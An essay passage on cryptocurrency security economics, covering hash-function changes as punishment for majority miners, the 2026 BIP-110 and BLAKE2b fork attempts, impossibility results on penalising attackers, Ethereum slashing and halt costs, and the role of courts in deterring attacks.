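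Buterin objects that this works only once. After the change, people would mine with general-purpose computers, at least at first, and changing the function again would not destroy the value of those computers. The attacker could return with rented computers and pay only the flow cost. Manufacturers might eventually design chips for the new function, which would make the threat of another change effective again. But buyers would pay less for these chips because they would remember what happened to the old ones. If buyers wanted a yearly return of 75% instead of 50%, the total value of the machines under Budish's formula would be about $5 billion instead of $7 billion at the same block reward.

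Like a price fall, the punishment would do little to deter some attackers. A pool operator or briber owns few machines, so the loss would fall on the pool's members or on miners who took a small bribe. A government that bought machines to destroy Bitcoin would already expect them to become worthless.

Bitcoin Gold's developers changed their hash function in response to an attack. They proposed the change on 24 May 2018, eight days after the attack began, and carried it out successfully. They hoped to escape the hash rate that people could rent for the old function, but attackers struck again in January and February 2020. The change was more an attempt to escape than to punish, and it made nobody's machines useless because graphics cards can compute many functions.

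### Two attempts to overrule the miners

In 2026, a group of Bitcoin users tried twice to go ahead without most of the miners.

The first attempt was BIP-110, a proposal to keep images, text and other data unrelated to payments out of transactions for a year. According to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Napad na Bitcoin hitro propadel* (2026), the proposal needed the support of 55% of the hash rate and had 2.53%. Its supporters enforced it anyway from block 961,632, on 8 August, which split the chain. Their branch gained two blocks in the first eight hours, while the main chain gained nearly fifty.

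The small branch had inherited the main chain's difficulty, and at that pace the next reset would have taken almost a year. A group that left SHA-256 in an emergency would have to lower the difficulty in the new software, or it would get stuck too. The main network carried on as before. Bitcoin's price rose 23.3% that month, according to the Korean report *비트코인 채굴 알고리즘 9월1일 BLAKE2b로 교체…BIP-110 실패 후 두번째 반란* (채, 2026).

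OCEAN, a mining pool whose chairman Luke Dashjr had promoted BIP-110, pointed its customers' machines at the small branch for about 18 hours. Miners objected that they had not clearly agreed to this, and OCEAN's hash rate fell by 96% in August. Dashjr left and the company bought back his shares. Members can evidently punish a pool that misuses their machines. But a miner with 59% of the hash rate could complete Budish's base-case attack in about a third of those 18 hours, so the punishment might come too late to save the victims.

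Dashjr's second attempt changed the hash function from SHA-256 to BLAKE2b, with a target date of 1 September. Bitcoin's ASICs can't compute BLAKE2b, although some machines built for another coin, Sia, might be able to. Shortly before the launch, no major exchange or wallet appeared to have publicly promised to support the new coin.

The developers got that far less than four weeks after the first split, so writing the software is not the main obstacle. To hurt SHA-256 miners, the new chain would have had to take bitcoin's users and value with it, and there is no sign that it did.

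Dashjr, who led the forks, described the miners as attackers, although neither fork was a response to a double spend or to blocked payments. He writes in *Draft BIP*, which sets out the BLAKE2b rules for other developers, that nearly all SHA-256 miners deliberately broke the BIP-110 rules and "attempted a hostile hard fork", meaning a change to Bitcoin's rules that others had not accepted. David Schwartz, a former chief technology officer of the payments company Ripple, said instead that BIP-110's supporters had gone from taking part in governance to attacking when they refused to accept defeat.

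Holders would have a much stronger reason to move if a majority miner had robbed exchanges or stopped all payments, so the failure of these forks is weak evidence of what they would do then. It is better evidence of how they would respond to a quieter attack, such as a majority blocking payments under sanctions law. That majority would claim to be obeying the rules, and users might split over whether it deserved punishment.

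### Why Bitcoin's software cannot punish only the attacker

Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that protocols like Bitcoin's cannot penalise an attacker without harming honest participants when participants may switch off and on as they like and the attacker controls at least half of the resources. This holds even if messages always arrive promptly.

The reasoning resembles the earlier example of a network failure between North and South America. Suppose two groups of miners, X and Y, have equal computing power. The attackers in X cut themselves off and mine as if Y did not exist. Y has to carry on without them, because a network that stopped whenever some miners stopped communicating would be useless. X then publishes a valid record that conflicts with Y's.

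Someone who joins at that point can't tell which group was honest, because the messages would look exactly the same if Y were the attacker and X were honest. So any rule that punishes the attacker in one case punishes honest miners in the other.

The proof is about what software can work out from messages. People who were online know that one branch appeared all at once, hours late, and could act on that, but everyone else would have to take their word for it.

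The theorem also covers proof-of-stake cryptocurrencies, which use locked coins instead of mining machines, if they keep the longest-chain rule. Ethereum gave up mining for proof of stake in September 2022, but it also changed the longest-chain rule. An Ethereum block becomes final only when the holders of two thirds of the locked coins have signed it.

Suppose people have locked 300 coins, and a block becomes final when it has signatures backed by 200 of them. Two conflicting final blocks need signatures backed by 400 coins, so at least 100 coins must have backed both. The signatures prove who cheated, and the software destroys those coins, which is called slashing. An attacker who started with 199 coins has at most 99 left, against 101 honest ones, so the honest participants have a majority and can restore order without losing any of their own coins.

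An attacker with 200 coins or more can avoid this penalty. Budish cites a proof by Tas and co-authors that such an attacker can withdraw the coins subject to the penalty before anyone confirms it, and explains that an attacker this large in effect controls the protocol's legal system. The positive result also needs a known limit on how long messages can take, though the limit can be days or weeks, which leaves time for people to contact each other by other means. Without a known limit, an attacker with a third of the coins could show two groups different records and sell its coins before the groups compared them.

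Slashing makes bribery more expensive too. A miner who takes a bribe to attack Bitcoin loses the same from a price fall as one who refuses, which is why Newman's small miners are so cheap to bribe. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden cite work by Deb and colleagues, who argue that if the protocol destroyed only the coins of those who took part, a bribe would have to cover the full loss of those coins.

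If the software fails to stop an attacker, Ethereum's users can agree to run a new version that deletes the attacker's deposits. Buterin thought in 2016 that an attack costing $50 million might be over in two days, and that the remaining holders might end up richer because there would be fewer coins. Unlike changing the hash function, deleting deposits punishes only the attacker and can be repeated after another attack.

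Ethereum is weaker against someone who only wants to stop it. An attacker with more than a third of the coins can withhold their signatures, and no block becomes final. Silence proves nothing, since a participant may simply have lost their internet connection, so the protocol takes coins away from silent participants only slowly. Budish calculates the cost as a share of the honest participants' coins, and repeats the calculation for a version of Ethereum that would require 90% of the coins to sign:

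| Length of the halt | Cost with two thirds needed, as now | Cost with 90% needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| 2 days | 0.37% | 0.08% |
| 1 week | 4.68% | 1.04% |
| 2 weeks | 20.53% | 4.56% |

Raising the threshold makes double spends harder and halts cheaper. Someone with a large short position might prefer the halt.

### Would the courts do it?

Ethereum's documentation advises falling back on the "social layer" against an attacker with two thirds of the coins. Budish takes the term to mean any source of trust outside the protocol, and suspects that it would include the courts if large sums were in dispute.

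Unlike Bitcoin's software, courts can examine evidence from outside the blockchain and punish only the guilty. A prosecutor could presumably treat a double spend against an exchange as fraud, and a short position taken just before an attack as market manipulation. It is less clear what crime a miner commits by ignoring other miners' blocks, since the software accepts the result.

Someone who expects to gain $100 million from an attack and sees a 10% chance of conviction would be deterred by L, the punishment term, only if they regarded the penalty as worse than losing $1 billion. A fine can't impose a loss that large on a company that has little left once its machines are worthless, but prison can deter the people who run it.

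The chance of conviction depends on who the attacker is. Large exchanges ask customers to prove their identity, which Moroz and colleagues think probably deters many of them from double spending. A listed mining company or a known pool operator would be easy to find. Someone who rented mining power anonymously and cashed out abroad would be harder to find. Domestic courts are no threat to a government or to miners acting on its orders.

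Budish accepts that legal punishment "would certainly work" where it can reach the attacker. But he objects that Nakamoto set out to build a system that needed no government, so relying on courts defeats its purpose. He also argues that if people can rely on courts, ordinary payments are cheaper than Bitcoin payments.

Suppose a buyer must pay a seller $1,000 before receiving goods. Without a court, the seller can keep the money and send nothing, so the buyer doesn't pay. If a court would reliably return the money and impose a large fine, the seller delivers and nobody has to go to court. One court can protect many deals, as one police force guards many banks, so its cost per deal falls as trade grows.

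Budish estimates an upper limit on the cost of trust in American finance by adding total US spending on police, prisons and courts to all that the financial industry earns. The total is roughly $1 trillion a year, or 0.1% of at least $1 quadrillion in transactions. The equivalent figure in his Bitcoin example was 30%, or 0.012% if the attacker's machines became worthless. The lower figure is competitive, but it depends on a collapse in bitcoin's price or on outside punishment.

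The objection is strong against the claim that Bitcoin needs no courts. It matters less to the question of whether an attack would be profitable, because a trader on a regulated exchange does face prison, whatever Nakamoto intended. Most trust in daily life has several sources. Budish gives the example of buying a cup of coffee, where the customer relies on the shop's reputation, food-safety law and good manners. But courts protect bitcoin best where they already protect bank payments, and least for people who use it because their courts are weak or their government is hostile.
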